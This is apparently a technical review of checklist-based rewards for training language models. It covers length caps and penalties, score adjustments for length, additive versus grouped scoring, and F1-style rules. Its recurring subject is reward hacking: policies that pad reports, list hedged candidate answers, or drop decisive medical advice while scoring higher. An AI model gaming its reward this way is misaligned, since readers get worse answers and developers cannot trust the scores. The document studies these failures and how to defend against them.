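*DEER* (2025), a benchmark of expert-level reports, found almost no association between word count and score across 800 reports, 16 for each of 50 tasks. It also checked each task separately, in case some favoured long reports and others short ones, and found little association in most. Its scores average five dimensions of report quality, so adding a fact may affect them less directly than it affects a score based on a list of required content. If so, the association between length and score found elsewhere reflects how much the reports cover more than a general preference for length.

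Most of the link between length and score in these benchmarks seems to come from content, and a smaller share depends on the judge. But none of the comparisons tracks a policy as it learns from the judge that scores it. A judge's preference for length that is worth a point or two has little effect on benchmark results, but training can amplify it over many steps.

*Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) compares three versions of a reward for models that answer questions about sound. With a checklist reward and a length penalty, response length stayed in a narrow band. Without the penalty, length kept growing and eventually surged, with no matching gain in correctness. With plain GRPO on the final outcome, responses shrank to almost nothing.

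### Caps and penalties

The crudest control is a hard cap, which stops generation after a fixed number of tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes). The length-control paper *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) uses a cap of 8,192 tokens in its main experiments. A cap limits computation, but it does not change what is rewarded below the limit. In the paragraph example, the policy would still write all 40 paragraphs under a 40-paragraph cap. The medical answers in Mahmoud and colleagues' study nearly tripled in length despite a cap. A report that reaches the cap is also cut off, possibly before its conclusion.

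Hua et al. (2026), in *Lingdan-V2*, used a soft cap for a model of traditional Chinese medicine. For a response of l tokens, their length term is

length term = min(−(l − 2,944) / 128, 0)

The length penalty is zero up to 2,944 tokens, −0.5 at 3,008 and −1 at the limit of 3,072. It encourages the policy to finish before the cutoff but not to write 1,000 tokens instead of 2,900, so it prevents truncated answers better than padded ones.

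A flat penalty charges for every unit of text from the start:

reward = coverage − c × length

This is the penalty in the paragraph example, and it removes the incentive to write forever. But c is hard to choose. If it is too low, the policy keeps padding, and if it is too high, the policy drops useful material or writes almost nothing.

Responses can shrink quickly when saying less is safer. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) used rewards to train two small models to write long answers that stay true to their sources. When the reward counted only whether sentences had support, one model's responses became sharply shorter within a few steps, since an answer with fewer sentences has fewer unsupported ones. The remedy was a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge. When the reward counted only coverage, coverage rose sharply but the share of supported material collapsed. The support-only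 experiment did not test a length penalty, but a large c would create much the same incentive to say less.

GRPO makes c harder to tune than the formula suggests. In a group of four reports with equal coverage, three of them 20 paragraphs long and one 19, the shorter report gets an advantage of about 1.7 whether c is 0.01 or 0.0001, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels c. Lowering c therefore weakens the pressure towards shorter reports only on questions where the reports differ in coverage.

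Subtracting a length penalty can also give a useless report a higher reward than a partly useful one. Suppose a question is so hard that a 20-paragraph report earns a coverage of only 0.15. With c at 0.01 per paragraph, that report gets −0.05, while a single useless paragraph gets −0.01. Multiplying coverage by a factor that falls with length avoids this, because a report with no coverage then gets zero however short it is.

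*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) tested this difference in reinforcement learning for language models. Additive penalties lowered the task reward at every weight tested, whereas with a multiplicative penalty the task reward kept improving throughout training. The paper also describes penalties based on the lengths of the other responses in the group, which remove the need for a fixed threshold such as 4,000 tokens. However, these relative penalties don't discourage padding if the whole group pads equally, because no response stands out as too long.

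### Rewarding brevity only in good answers

The makers of the medical model in *Baichuan-M2* (2025) found that under checklist rewards its responses tended to "cover everything", which added redundancy and made more work for the reader. They did not want to shorten answers that were still poor, so they paid a bonus for brevity only after quality was high enough. For a response of length L, the bonus is

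bonus = 4 / √L, if the group's quality mark is above a set threshold and the response's own checklist score reaches that mark; otherwise 0

The bonus is added to the checklist score, which runs from 0 to 1. A qualifying response gets 0.20 at 400 tokens, 0.10 at 1,600 and 0.05 at 6,400.

The report defines the quality mark inconsistently. The text puts it at the 80th percentile of the group's checklist scores, but the formula uses the 0.2 quantile, which about 80% of the responses match or beat. The formula sets a much weaker condition, because all but the worst fifth of the group competes on length instead of only the best fifth.

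Even among responses that qualify, a shorter response can beat one that covers more of the checklist. A response with a checklist score of 0.70 and 6,400 tokens gets a final score of 0.75, while one with a checklist score of 0.66 and 1,600 tokens gets 0.76. Whether that is a fault depends on what the shorter response left out, which could be as minor as a sentence about keeping a sleep diary or as serious as a warning about a drug interaction.

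The condition also fails to discourage padding on the hardest questions. When the group never reaches the threshold, no response gets the bonus, so padding doesn't reduce the reward. The policy is also least able to predict the checklist items on these questions, so the incentive to add paragraphs that might satisfy one is strongest there.

*Baichuan-M2* reports that the bonus shortened responses while their scores on a random subset of HealthBench continued to rise. This is encouraging because HealthBench tends to favour longer answers. But HealthBench is a checklist test, and a comparison by readers without a checklist would better show whether the shorter answers were an improvement.

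*Baichuan-M2* also changes how the update treats long responses. The standard GRPO formula, which Jia and colleagues reproduce, divides each response's contribution by its own length. If two responses are equally bad and one is four times as long, the update discourages each token in the longer one only a quarter as strongly, so the policy unlearns long failures more slowly per token. *Baichuan-M2* divides by a fixed maximum length instead, which discourages every token in equally bad responses by the same amount. When reports are growing, this formula is worth checking along with the reward, because changing the judge or the checklist would not remove its effect.

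### Adjusting scores for length

Length can also be corrected after the marking. OpenAI does this in its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 (a system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's test results). The card concedes that long answers can artificially raise scores on HealthBench and on HealthBench Professional, a related test of how well models serve clinicians. The adjustment is

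adjusted score = raw score − k × (length − 2,000) / 500

where length is in characters and scores run from 0 to 100. OpenAI estimated k by running several of its models at different verbosity settings and measuring how much the extra text raised the score. The result was 2.99 points per 500 characters for HealthBench, 3.92 for its hard subset and 1.47 for HealthBench Professional. For HealthBench Consensus, where all the models score around 95 and have little left to gain, it was only 0.20.

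On HealthBench the adjustment changes the verdict on one model completely:

| Model | Mean length (characters) | Raw score | Adjusted score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |

GPT-5.1 falls from first place to last, and the other four keep their order. A longer answer can still score higher after a length adjustment. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.5 wrote about 500 characters more than GPT-5.4 and led by 5.3 points before the length adjustment and 3.7 after.

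The value of k reflects all the ways extra text raises a score, including by adding useful information, so the adjustment doesn't isolate padding. It subtracts the average gain from extra length, and a longer answer improves a model's adjusted score only if the extra text adds more than that average. That seems fair for comparing models, though it undervalues an answer that was long because the patient's problem was complicated.

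The same formula would be risky as a training reward. Answers under 2,000 characters receive a bonus, so an empty answer would start with 12 points on HealthBench and nearly 16 on the hard subset, where GPT-5.5's adjusted score is only 31.5. A linear penalty also fits very long texts poorly, since each extra paragraph adds less to the score. At 6.5 characters per word, one of the 7,500-word reports from Google's research agent would lose about 280 points on a 100-point scale. Anyone adjusting research report scores for length has to estimate a new k and probably use a curve instead of a straight line.

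Wang and colleagues tried two length corrections on research reports and got different results. When they adjusted scores with a regression on length, Claude Opus 5.5 stayed in first place under both judges. When they compared only reports of similar length, Claude won 52% of its comparisons and GLM-5.3 won 60%. Before correction, Claude led GLM by only 1 to 2 points, so a ranking this close may depend on the correction chosen.

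### Questions that need length

An objection to all these controls is that long reports are often long because they are more complete. *DRBench Pro* takes this view of its own test. Its main comparison lets agents write as much as their settings allow, because a common length would also test how well they compress and select material. Models also follow length targets imprecisely. When the benchmark set a target of 1,200 words, MiniMax and GLM models tended to exceed it and Gemma tended to fall short.

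The objection is valid, within limits, and a flat penalty shows why. In an invented example, two questions each have equally weighted criteria, and every useful paragraph meets exactly one criterion. "Does melatonin help with jet lag?" has 5 criteria, and a request for a survey of insomnia treatments has 40. The coverage score is divided by the total weight, so a useful paragraph adds 0.20 to the jet-lag answer's score and 0.025 to the survey's.

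With a penalty of 0.01 per paragraph, both reports score highest when they cover everything, with 0.95 for the jet-lag answer and 0.60 for the survey. With a penalty of 0.03, the jet-lag answer still does best with all five paragraphs, scoring 0.85. But each paragraph of the survey now loses more to the penalty than it adds in coverage, so an empty survey scores highest, even though the full one contains exactly what the reader requested. A penalty that looks mild on narrow questions can therefore ruin the answers to broad ones, and no single value of c is right for a training set with both kinds.

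But the objection justifies extra length only when it adds content, so it doesn't justify giving a report that covers 5 things the same allowance as one that covers 40. A formula from 2003 ties the permitted length to the number of facts found.

It comes from a pilot evaluation for AQUAINT, a research programme on question answering sponsored by the US Department of Defense. The organisers had to score answers to questions such as "Who is Christopher Reeve?", for which human assessors drew up a list of facts and marked some as vital. Voorhees, in *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*, saw that coverage alone would not do, since a system that returned the entire document collection would get a perfect score. Precision, the share of an answer's facts that belong on the list, was also out of reach, because assessors found it unworkable to count every fact in an answer. Length served as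 a rough substitute:

allowance = 100 characters × number of listed facts found

precision = 1 if the answer fits the allowance, otherwise allowance / length

recall = vital facts found / vital facts on the list

F = (β² + 1) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

The character count excludes spaces, and β sets how much more recall counts than precision. Non-vital facts on the list added to the allowance but not to recall, so a system neither gained nor lost by including them. A weighted checklist usually has no such neutral category, and in the insomnia checklist even the sleep diary earns a point.

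In the pilot's worked example, an answer of under 200 characters contained three listed facts about Reeve, two of them vital out of a possible three. The table compares it with two invented versions, padded to 1,200 characters:

| Answer | Allowance | Precision | Recall | F with β = 5 | F with β = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 300 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Padded, no new fact | 300 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
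| Padded, third vital fact found | 400 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.50 |

The pilot used β = 5, which favors padding. Adding about a thousand characters lowers the reward by 0.05 if they don't contain the missing fact and raises it by 0.25 if they do, so padding raises the expected reward whenever the chance of including the fact is above roughly one in six. With β = 1, padding never raises the expected reward.

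Voorhees called the choice of 5 arbitrary, though it reflected how much weight the assessors gave to content. It also produced a ranking close to the assessors' own. Across 25 questions and eight sets of answers, the two systems the assessors liked best ranked highest, and both were fairly wordy, averaging about 940 and 1,120 characters per answer. When the formula gave precision more weight, a terse system averaging 165 characters rose to first place. So the assessors were willing to accept some extra text for more content, at least when answers were only a paragraph or two long. Voorhees announced that TREC, NIST's evaluation series for search systems, would use the same method in 2003. Definition questions became one of three question types in the main task of its question-answering track that year, according to NIST's *Overview*.

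Unlike a flat penalty, the allowance adjusts to the two invented questions, giving a survey that covers 40 treatments eight times the space of a jet-lag answer that covers five points. The allowance would have to be larger, though, since 100 characters is enough to say that someone is an actor but not to compare a therapy with a drug.

The harder problem is that the length allowance depends on accurate marks. Human assessors decided which facts an answer contained in the pilot, but a model does this in checklist training, and every undeserved credit would both raise the coverage score and permit more text. With a judge as lenient as the weak one in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, a policy could gain a good deal of extra length for facts it never stated.

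## Padding a report with loosely relevant facts

Padding is material that is true and on topic but doesn't help the reader decide. Suppose someone asks whether to start taking sleeping pills for chronic insomnia. A sentence on how many adults have insomnia is padding, because the reader would make the same choice without it. Even a full page comparing the long-run effects of pills and therapy is not padding, because it could affect that choice.

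A report can contain more padding without getting longer. Under a word limit, a policy can replace a comparison of pills and therapy with facts that are easier to supply. A length penalty doesn't prevent that swap. Whether the swap raises the reward depends on how the scoring software combines the checklist marks.

### How easy criteria make up for a hard one

Most checklist rewards use additive aggregation, the weighted sum described in the first section, so a report can miss a hard criterion and earn the points back on easy ones.

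Suppose the checklist for a question from someone with chest pain has one decisive criterion with a weight of 5 (telling the person to call an ambulance) and ten minor criteria with a weight of 1 each, such as reminding the person to note when the pain began. Report A gives the decisive advice and meets four minor criteria. Report B omits the advice and meets all ten minor criteria.

| Report | Decisive criterion | Minor criteria | Weighted sum | Two groups |
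| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | met | 4 of 10 | 9/15 | 9/15 |
| B | missed | 10 of 10 | 10/15 | 6/15 |

B scores one point higher than A under the sum. In a GRPO group with four reports like A and four like B, each B gets an advantage of +1 and each A gets −1, so the update makes the omission more common.

The last column uses conjunctive grouping, which gives credit for a group of criteria only when the report meets all of them. One group contains the decisive criterion and the four minor ones that A meets, and the other contains the remaining six. A still scores 9, while B loses all its points from the first group and scores 6.

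This outcome depends on a convenient choice of groups. If the first group also contained a fifth minor criterion that A misses, A would score 0 and B would score 5/15.

Raising the weight of the decisive criterion is simpler, and any weight above 6 puts A ahead. But if the checklist had twenty minor criteria and B met them all, the weight would have to be above 16.

A veto is the strictest option. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, trained a model on questions about images and labelled each criterion as essential or additional. An answer gets zero reward if it fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. With the ambulance advice as the only essential criterion, B would get nothing and A would keep 9/15. The drawback is that on hard questions every attempt may fail an essential criterion, in which case they all score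 zero and GRPO has nothing to learn from.

### Higher coverage, worse medical advice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), the most detailed study of compensation in training, trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, to answer medical questions without search. The checklists came from RubricHub, a collection that Mahmoud and colleagues also used. The model Doubao-mini marked each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward was the weighted sum of these marks. The researchers ran GRPO for 300 steps and repeated the training with three random seeds.

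They then tested the policies on HealthBench with two sets of criteria. The coverage score uses the criteria specific to each conversation, which resemble the training checklists. The other score, which the researchers call appropriateness, uses consensus criteria that physicians wrote to apply across many conversations. These check whether the answer gets the decision right for the user. For example, one penalizes an answer that buries an emergency referral in text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both scores, which are out of 100.

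Training raised the 4B model's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The 8B model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Most of the drop came early. When the researchers retrained the 4B model and saved it every 50 steps, appropriateness had already fallen from 55.8 to 35.9 at the first save.

The average answer grew from about 3,000 to 11,700 characters. When one test user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both consensus criteria for that message. One criterion requires a referral that is not too wordy or indirect. The other requires the answer either to find out what would make this an emergency or to give advice for each likely case.

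The size of the loss depends on the judge. Appropriateness fell by 28 points under DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 19 under GPT-5.6-luna and only 8 under Doubao-lite, which belongs to the same family as the training judge. The loss itself is more certain than its size. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna also compared answers without a checklist, and they preferred the untrained model in 66% and 94%, respectively, of the pairs where they picked a consistent winner. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same reversal.

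### What the reward pays for

A small model often lacks the clinical reasoning to decide correctly whether a case is an emergency, but it needs no such reasoning to add a reminder to drink water. If both criteria have the same weight, the reminder is the easier way to raise the reward.

The researchers measured this incentive by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a specific checklist item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Naming only the general topic lowered it by 0.4 points, and recommending a needless high-risk test raised it by 0.3. Deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9 points, a smaller change than the 1.1-point gain from paraphrasing alone. If these effects are additive, an answer that drops its key advice and names one more item would score about six points higher than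 the original.

The edit closest to padding added correct, relevant material that no criterion required, and it raised the reward by 22.7 points. This is puzzling because a checklist shouldn't reward material outside it. Either some of the material met criteria by accident, or the judge gave credit for material that only resembled what the criteria required. The second would be a judge error, which would affect how much of the coverage hacking can be attributed to aggregation.

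The edits show what the reward pays for, and training could in principle have found something else. But Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policy with the strong judge followed a similar pattern. Apart from the large gain in safety disclaimers, the share of criteria it met rose by 23 percentage points for mentioning a topic and 18 for listing items, but by only 12.5 for specific medical assertions, the category with the most weight. (Style criteria rose by just 6 points, though the untrained model already met over half of them.)

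### Length, weights and other explanations

A fourfold increase in length is an obvious suspect. The researchers tested it and several other explanations on the 4B model, always keeping the weighted sum:

| Change to the training | Coverage | Appropriateness | Mean length (characters) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Response limit halved | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Criteria reweighted | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
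| Weak KL penalty (0.01) | 27.7 | 27.9 | 12,300 |
| Strong KL penalty (0.04) | 28.4 | 49.3 | 4,100 |
| Untrained model | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |

Halving the response limit made the answers 42% shorter but barely changed their appropriateness. A large cut in length can therefore leave the problem in place, as one would expect if the policy kept the padding and dropped other content. The shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so this test doesn't rule out a benefit from much shorter answers.

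The reweighting tripled the weight of criteria labelled critical, removed formatting and duplicate criteria, and gave a small negative weight to criteria that rewarded needless tests. It had no benefit, perhaps because it was too mild. Critical criteria made up 13.5% of the total, so if all weights started equal, tripling theirs would bring their share of the available points to under 40%. A criterion's real influence can also differ from its nominal weight. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that two equally weighted criteria can contribute unequal gains even when the judge correctly tells met from unmet, because the gap between its scores for met and unmet may be wider on one criterion than on the other.

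A KL penalty lowers the policy's reward as its word probabilities move away from the original model's. The weak penalty reduced coverage without restoring appropriateness. The strong penalty restored most of the lost appropriateness, but mainly by preventing the policy from changing much.

GPT-5.6-luna ranked eleven models in nearly the same order as DeepSeek-V4-Pro (rank correlation 0.84), so the result isn't specific to one evaluator. But this check covers only the judge used for evaluation. Doubao-mini supplied the reward in every checklist run, and the researchers did not train with a better judge. Doubao-lite passed answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed on 27.5% of the physicians' criteria before training and on 44 to 46% afterwards. The policy may therefore have learned some of what this family of judges wrongly accepts, along with how to compensate.

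### Scoring criteria together

The study's remedy, ProRubric, applies conjunctive grouping to whole checklists. Before training, a language model sorts each question's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation. It rewrites each group as a paragraph ending with a failure clause, a condition that fails the group regardless of what else the answer contains. The judge then gives one verdict per group, and each group's weight is the sum of its criteria's weights.

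For a question about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric turned 32 criteria into four groups: recognizing an emergency (weight 59), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). An answer that describes the causes, tests and terminology well but never recommends urgent care loses only the first group's points and scores 174/233, or 0.75. Grouping stops an answer from making up for a missed criterion with others in the same group, but the group scores are still added in a weighted sum.

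The researchers also tried two simpler changes that kept the wording of every criterion. One used ProRubric's grouping without its rewriting. The other was whole-checklist scoring, in which the judge reads all the criteria and gives the answer a single mark from 1 to 10, much like the best variant in Gunjal and colleagues' study.

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness | Mean length (characters) |
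| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Original criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| Whole-checklist score | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 35.1 | 36.3 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 33.5 | 36.9 | 9,600 |

ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28 points lost in appropriateness and had higher coverage than the sum. Its answers were 3,000 characters longer than those from the length-limited run in the previous table, yet scored almost ten points higher. This is the study's best evidence that length alone does not explain the drop in appropriateness.

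But whole-checklist scoring did just as well in medicine without any regrouping, and with the 8B model it scored slightly higher than ProRubric (47.6 against 45.8). However, it doesn't give developers a record of which criterion earned each point. All-or-nothing credit doesn't seem essential either, since partial credit for each group gave nearly the same result. In all three approaches, the judge no longer scores each criterion alone and adds up the results.

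Grouping rewards the decisive step well only once the policy is already good at the rest of the group. In the chest-pain example, suppose a policy meets each of the four minor criteria in the decisive group half the time, independently. Learning to give the ambulance advice then raises its expected reward by 0.6 × 0.5⁴, or about 0.04, because the rest of the group usually fails. Under summed scoring, the same advice would add 5/15, or 0.33. If the policy meets each minor criterion 90% of the time, the gain under grouping rises to 0.39.

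Larger groups also produce more ties. With a single group per checklist, all eight answers received the same reward in about two-thirds of the sets, so those sets gave the policy no training signal. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* also warns that reducing each judgment to met or unmet produces many ties.

None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's 54.1. One reason is that ProRubric still rewards extra material. In 35 medical answers where the researchers could add material in two comparable ways, appending it raised the reward by 41 points under the sum and by 49 under ProRubric. The sample is small and unrepresentative, but the result makes sense because an addition that completes a group earns the whole group's weight.

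ProRubric with the weak KL penalty came closer to the untrained model, scoring 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage with answers of only 4,900 characters. Fine-tuning the 4B model to imitate high-scoring answers, without reinforcement learning, gave 66.3 for appropriateness, above the untrained model, and about the same coverage as ProRubric. Imitation hurt performance elsewhere, including a loss of 12 points on a graduate-level science test for the 8B model. Still, a developer who wanted only good medical answers from these small models would have little reason to choose any of the checklist rewards over imitation.

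### Aggregation or missing criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues attributed the reversal to what the checklists leave out, chiefly criteria against errors and irrelevant material, while the ProRubric researchers attributed it to adding up the scores for individual criteria.

The run that grouped the original criteria without rewriting them is the cleanest test of the sum's effect. It recovered 8.9 points, about a third of the loss, and missing criteria can't explain the recovery because the run added nothing to the checklist. Whole-checklist scoring recovered a little more, but it is a weaker test because a judge who gives one overall mark can deduct points for rambling even if no criterion mentions it. This method may therefore partly make up for the missing criteria.

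Even in the cleaner test, some of the 8.9 points may come from protection against judge errors. A sum rewards every item the judge wrongly credits, whereas grouping rewards such an item only if the judge also passes everything else in its group.

Some of the other damage comes from missing criteria. Adding a needless high-risk test did not lower the score when the criteria were summed, because no criterion forbade it, and grouping the original criteria barely changed that (−1.4 points). With ProRubric's failure clauses, the same edit lowered the score by 5.8 points.

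Mahmoud and colleagues suggested adding targeted negative criteria as a next experiment. The ProRubric researchers ran something close to it by adding one fixed criterion to every checklist: answer what the user asked, stay in scope and suit the person asking. They gave this criterion between a sixth and a third of the new total weight.

| | Without the extra criterion | With it |
| --- | --- | --- |
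| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

When the criteria were simply summed, adding the extra criterion raised the appropriateness score by 8.2 points, almost as much as grouping the original criteria did. The benefits of ProRubric and the extra criterion largely added up. The researchers do not count the criterion as part of their method because it measures nearly the same thing as the test. That is a fair reason not to advertise the gain, but it doesn't weaken the case that the original checklist was missing something readers care about.

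So both explanations are partly right, at least for these medical checklists. With both remedies in place, the policy remained 11 points below the untrained model. Neither study tested whether grouping reduces the number of false claims, the most serious fault that Mahmoud and colleagues found. Grouping could strengthen an existing criterion against errors by letting it void a whole group, but it can't penalize an error that no criterion covers.

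Better wording is another possible remedy. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) instructs checklist writers to avoid a mere list of "whether A is mentioned" and to use criteria such as whether a section advances the task and whether later parts build on earlier ones. These should be harder to meet by padding. However, when the ProRubric researchers rewrote science criteria one by one in a more holistic style and still summed the scores, appropriateness rose by only about two points. Those criteria were already fairly demanding, so rewriting might help more in medicine.

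### Criteria that presuppose others

ProRubric treats all the criteria in a group as equally necessary. A more selective remedy is to record which criteria depend on others. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) observed in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* that summing scores can give credit for a criterion whose precondition has failed, such as good use of evidence when the evidence itself is wrong. They call this false credit propagation. The same problem affects penalties: an answer shouldn't lose points for omitting a medical caveat if it gave no medical advice.

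In their method, GEAR, a language model reads each checklist before training and links criteria to their prerequisites. The software then reduces the mark of a dependent criterion:

adjusted mark = mark × product over its prerequisites of [q + (1 − q) × λ]

Here q is the prerequisite's own adjusted mark, and λ is the share of credit the dependent criterion keeps when the prerequisite fails. Lv and colleagues set λ to 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 when the dependent criterion makes no sense without it. The reduction is smaller when the judge gives the prerequisite half credit than when the prerequisite clearly fails.

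Suppose that four of the minor criteria in the chest-pain example, such as what to do while waiting for the ambulance, strongly depend on the ambulance advice, and that report A meets these four. Report B, which omits the advice, now gets 0.2 points for each of them and full credit for the other six. It scores 6.8/15 and loses to A, which scores 9/15. But if none of the minor criteria depends on the advice, B keeps its 10/15 and still wins. GEAR reduces credit for details that depend on a missing point, but padding often consists of facts that don't depend on any other point.

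Lv and colleagues trained two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, on medical, writing and legal checklists, without search. The seven-billion-parameter model averaged 66.4 out of 100 with the sum of the marks and 72.6 with GEAR. On the medical questions, randomly rewired links did slightly worse than the sum, so the gain there depended on sensible links. Writing the preconditions into the criteria and summing the marks as usual achieved a little over half of the total gain, averaged across both models.

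These scores measure how well the answers met the benchmarks' own checklists, so they can't show whether padding fell. A blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers is more informative. Human judges preferred GEAR's answer in 73% of the pairs that weren't ties, but they assessed how well the answers fit the checklist, not whether an expert would find them correct.

Cancelling all credit for a dependent criterion when its prerequisite failed averaged 64.0, worse than the sum. Lv and colleagues think this discards deserved credit when the judge is unreliable. This result seems to conflict with the success of all-or-nothing groups in the ProRubric study. The judges may explain the difference. Lv and colleagues used an eight-billion-parameter model as the training judge, and a single mistake about a prerequisite could cancel several correct marks. This is a guess, since the studies also used different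 models and groupings.

### When breadth is the goal

ProRubric also trained separate policies for science, general dialogue and writing. For comparison across domains, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored the answers on four general criteria: whether they address the main request first, suit the user, avoid unhelpful or repeated material, and separate supported claims from uncertain ones. The first two columns of numbers show how this version of appropriateness changed from the untrained 4B model. The last two show how much the weighted-sum reward rose after edits to the untrained model's answers.

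| Domain | Change with the sum | Change with ProRubric | Gain from naming an item | Gain from unrequested material |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

In science, reports received no credit for just naming an item, because a typical criterion asks for a derivation. Unrequested material still raised the reward, so the policy had a reason to pad with real science. Grouping the original criteria and whole-checklist scoring each recovered at most 3.2 points in this domain, while ProRubric recovered 7.5 points. The science checklists also averaged only 7.5 criteria, compared with 27 to 32 in the other domains, so the subject may matter less than the structure of the checklist.

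The results for writing are hard to explain by compensation. The reward gave almost as much credit for unrequested material in writing as in medicine, yet the answers improved under the plain sum. The researchers don't explain why. Evidently, a reward that credits padding doesn't always produce worse answers, perhaps because some tasks give the policy better ways to earn the same points.

ResearchQA is closest to a research agent's work, although the policies again answered without search. Its questions often call for a survey of a field. The policy trained on the plain sum covered slightly more than ProRubric, scoring 62.9 against 61.1 for the 4B model and 65.8 against 64.9 for the 8B. The differences are about as large as the variation between training runs, but they fit the researchers' observation that ProRubric's answers summarize the main methods and sometimes omit niche ones that the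 other policy lists.

After training on the sum, answers covered more but were much more redundant. On ResearchQA questions, the share of answers free of unhelpful or repeated material fell by about 35 percentage points. Judging without a checklist, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained policy's answer to the untrained model's in 262 of 300 comparisons. GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in only 15 and chose the untrained model's in 151, with no consistent winner in the rest. The two judges disagree about whether the additional coverage is worth the reading time, and the study had no human readers to settle the question.

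## Hedged lists of candidate claims and contradiction checks

A policy can raise its coverage score with padding, which can be entirely true, or with claims that cannot all be true. In hedged enumeration, the policy names many candidate answers, with little commitment to any, so that one of them matches the checklist. Suppose a reader asks in which year regulators first approved a certain sleeping pill, and the agent finds pages that give 2014, 2015 and 2016. If the report mentions all three, one of them will probably match, but the reader still won't know which year is right.

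### Hedges, disputes and probabilities

Two honest ways of writing about uncertainty also put several answers on the page. One is to report a real dispute between sources. A report might say that the regulator's register gives 2014 while the manufacturer's history gives 2015, apparently counting from the first sale. The reader learns who claims what and can check the register. The other is to state a calibrated probability for each answer, such as 50% for 2014, 30% for 2015 and 20% for 2016. (Probabilities are calibrated if answers given 30% turn out to be right about 30% of the time.)

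A hedged list leaves this information out. A rough test is whether the reader can tell which answer is considered most likely, or why none could be chosen. A policy could learn to pass this test by attaching made-up percentages to every list. Nobody could detect this from one report, but it would show up over many questions if answers given 30% were right far more or less than 30% of the time.

### What each scoring rule pays

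Suppose the three probabilities above are accurate and exactly one year is right. The policy can name 2014 alone, the two most likely years, or all three. The best choice depends on the scoring rule.

A presence criterion such as "gives the year of first approval" is scored 1 if the right year appears anywhere in the report. Suppose the right year is one of three candidates, and 2014 has a 50% chance of being right. A report that lists all three years is certain to score 1, while a report that gives only 2014 scores 0.5 on average.

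F1 discourages this. It is the F formula from the section on length with β = 1, except that precision is now the share of the given answers that are correct and doesn't depend on length. Recall is the share of the correct answers that were given:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the report names two years and one is right, precision is 1/2 and recall is 1, so F1 is 2/3. The probability that one of the two is right is 0.8, so the expected F1 is 0.53. If the report names all three years, precision is 1/3 and F1 is always 0.50. The table also includes a version of F1 that weights recall more heavily, and a rule that gives credit only if the report names the correct year and no others.

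| Scoring rule | 2014 only | 2014 and 2015 | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Presence criterion | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| F with β = 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Exact answer only | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

F1 removes most of the incentive to list everything, but naming two years still scores slightly higher than naming one. When only one answer is right, adding the next candidate raises expected F1 if its probability is more than half the expected F1 of the list so far. Here 2015 exceeds that threshold (0.30 against 0.25) and 2016 does not (0.20 against 0.27). The threshold falls as the policy becomes less certain. With ten equally likely years, expected F1 is 0.10 for naming one and 0.18 for naming all ten, so F1 favors the longest lists on the questions where the policy is least certain.

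The row with β = 2 matters because some developers train with it. *Harness-1* (2026) uses it in the part of a search agent's reward that scores the set of items the agent selected. It may suit a search stage, where a later step can filter out bad items but can't recover missing ones. But if it were used to reward the final answer to the approval question, the full list would again be the best choice.

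Some rewards compute F1 over words instead of answers. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) defines a reward that does this by comparing the set of words in the model's answer with the set in the reference answer. If the reference is "Canberra", the answer "Canberra or Sydney" has a precision of 1/3, because "or" and "Sydney" both count against it, and an F1 of 0.50. But a wrong answer can score as high or higher. For example, "University of Leeds" scores 0.67 when the right answer is "University of York".

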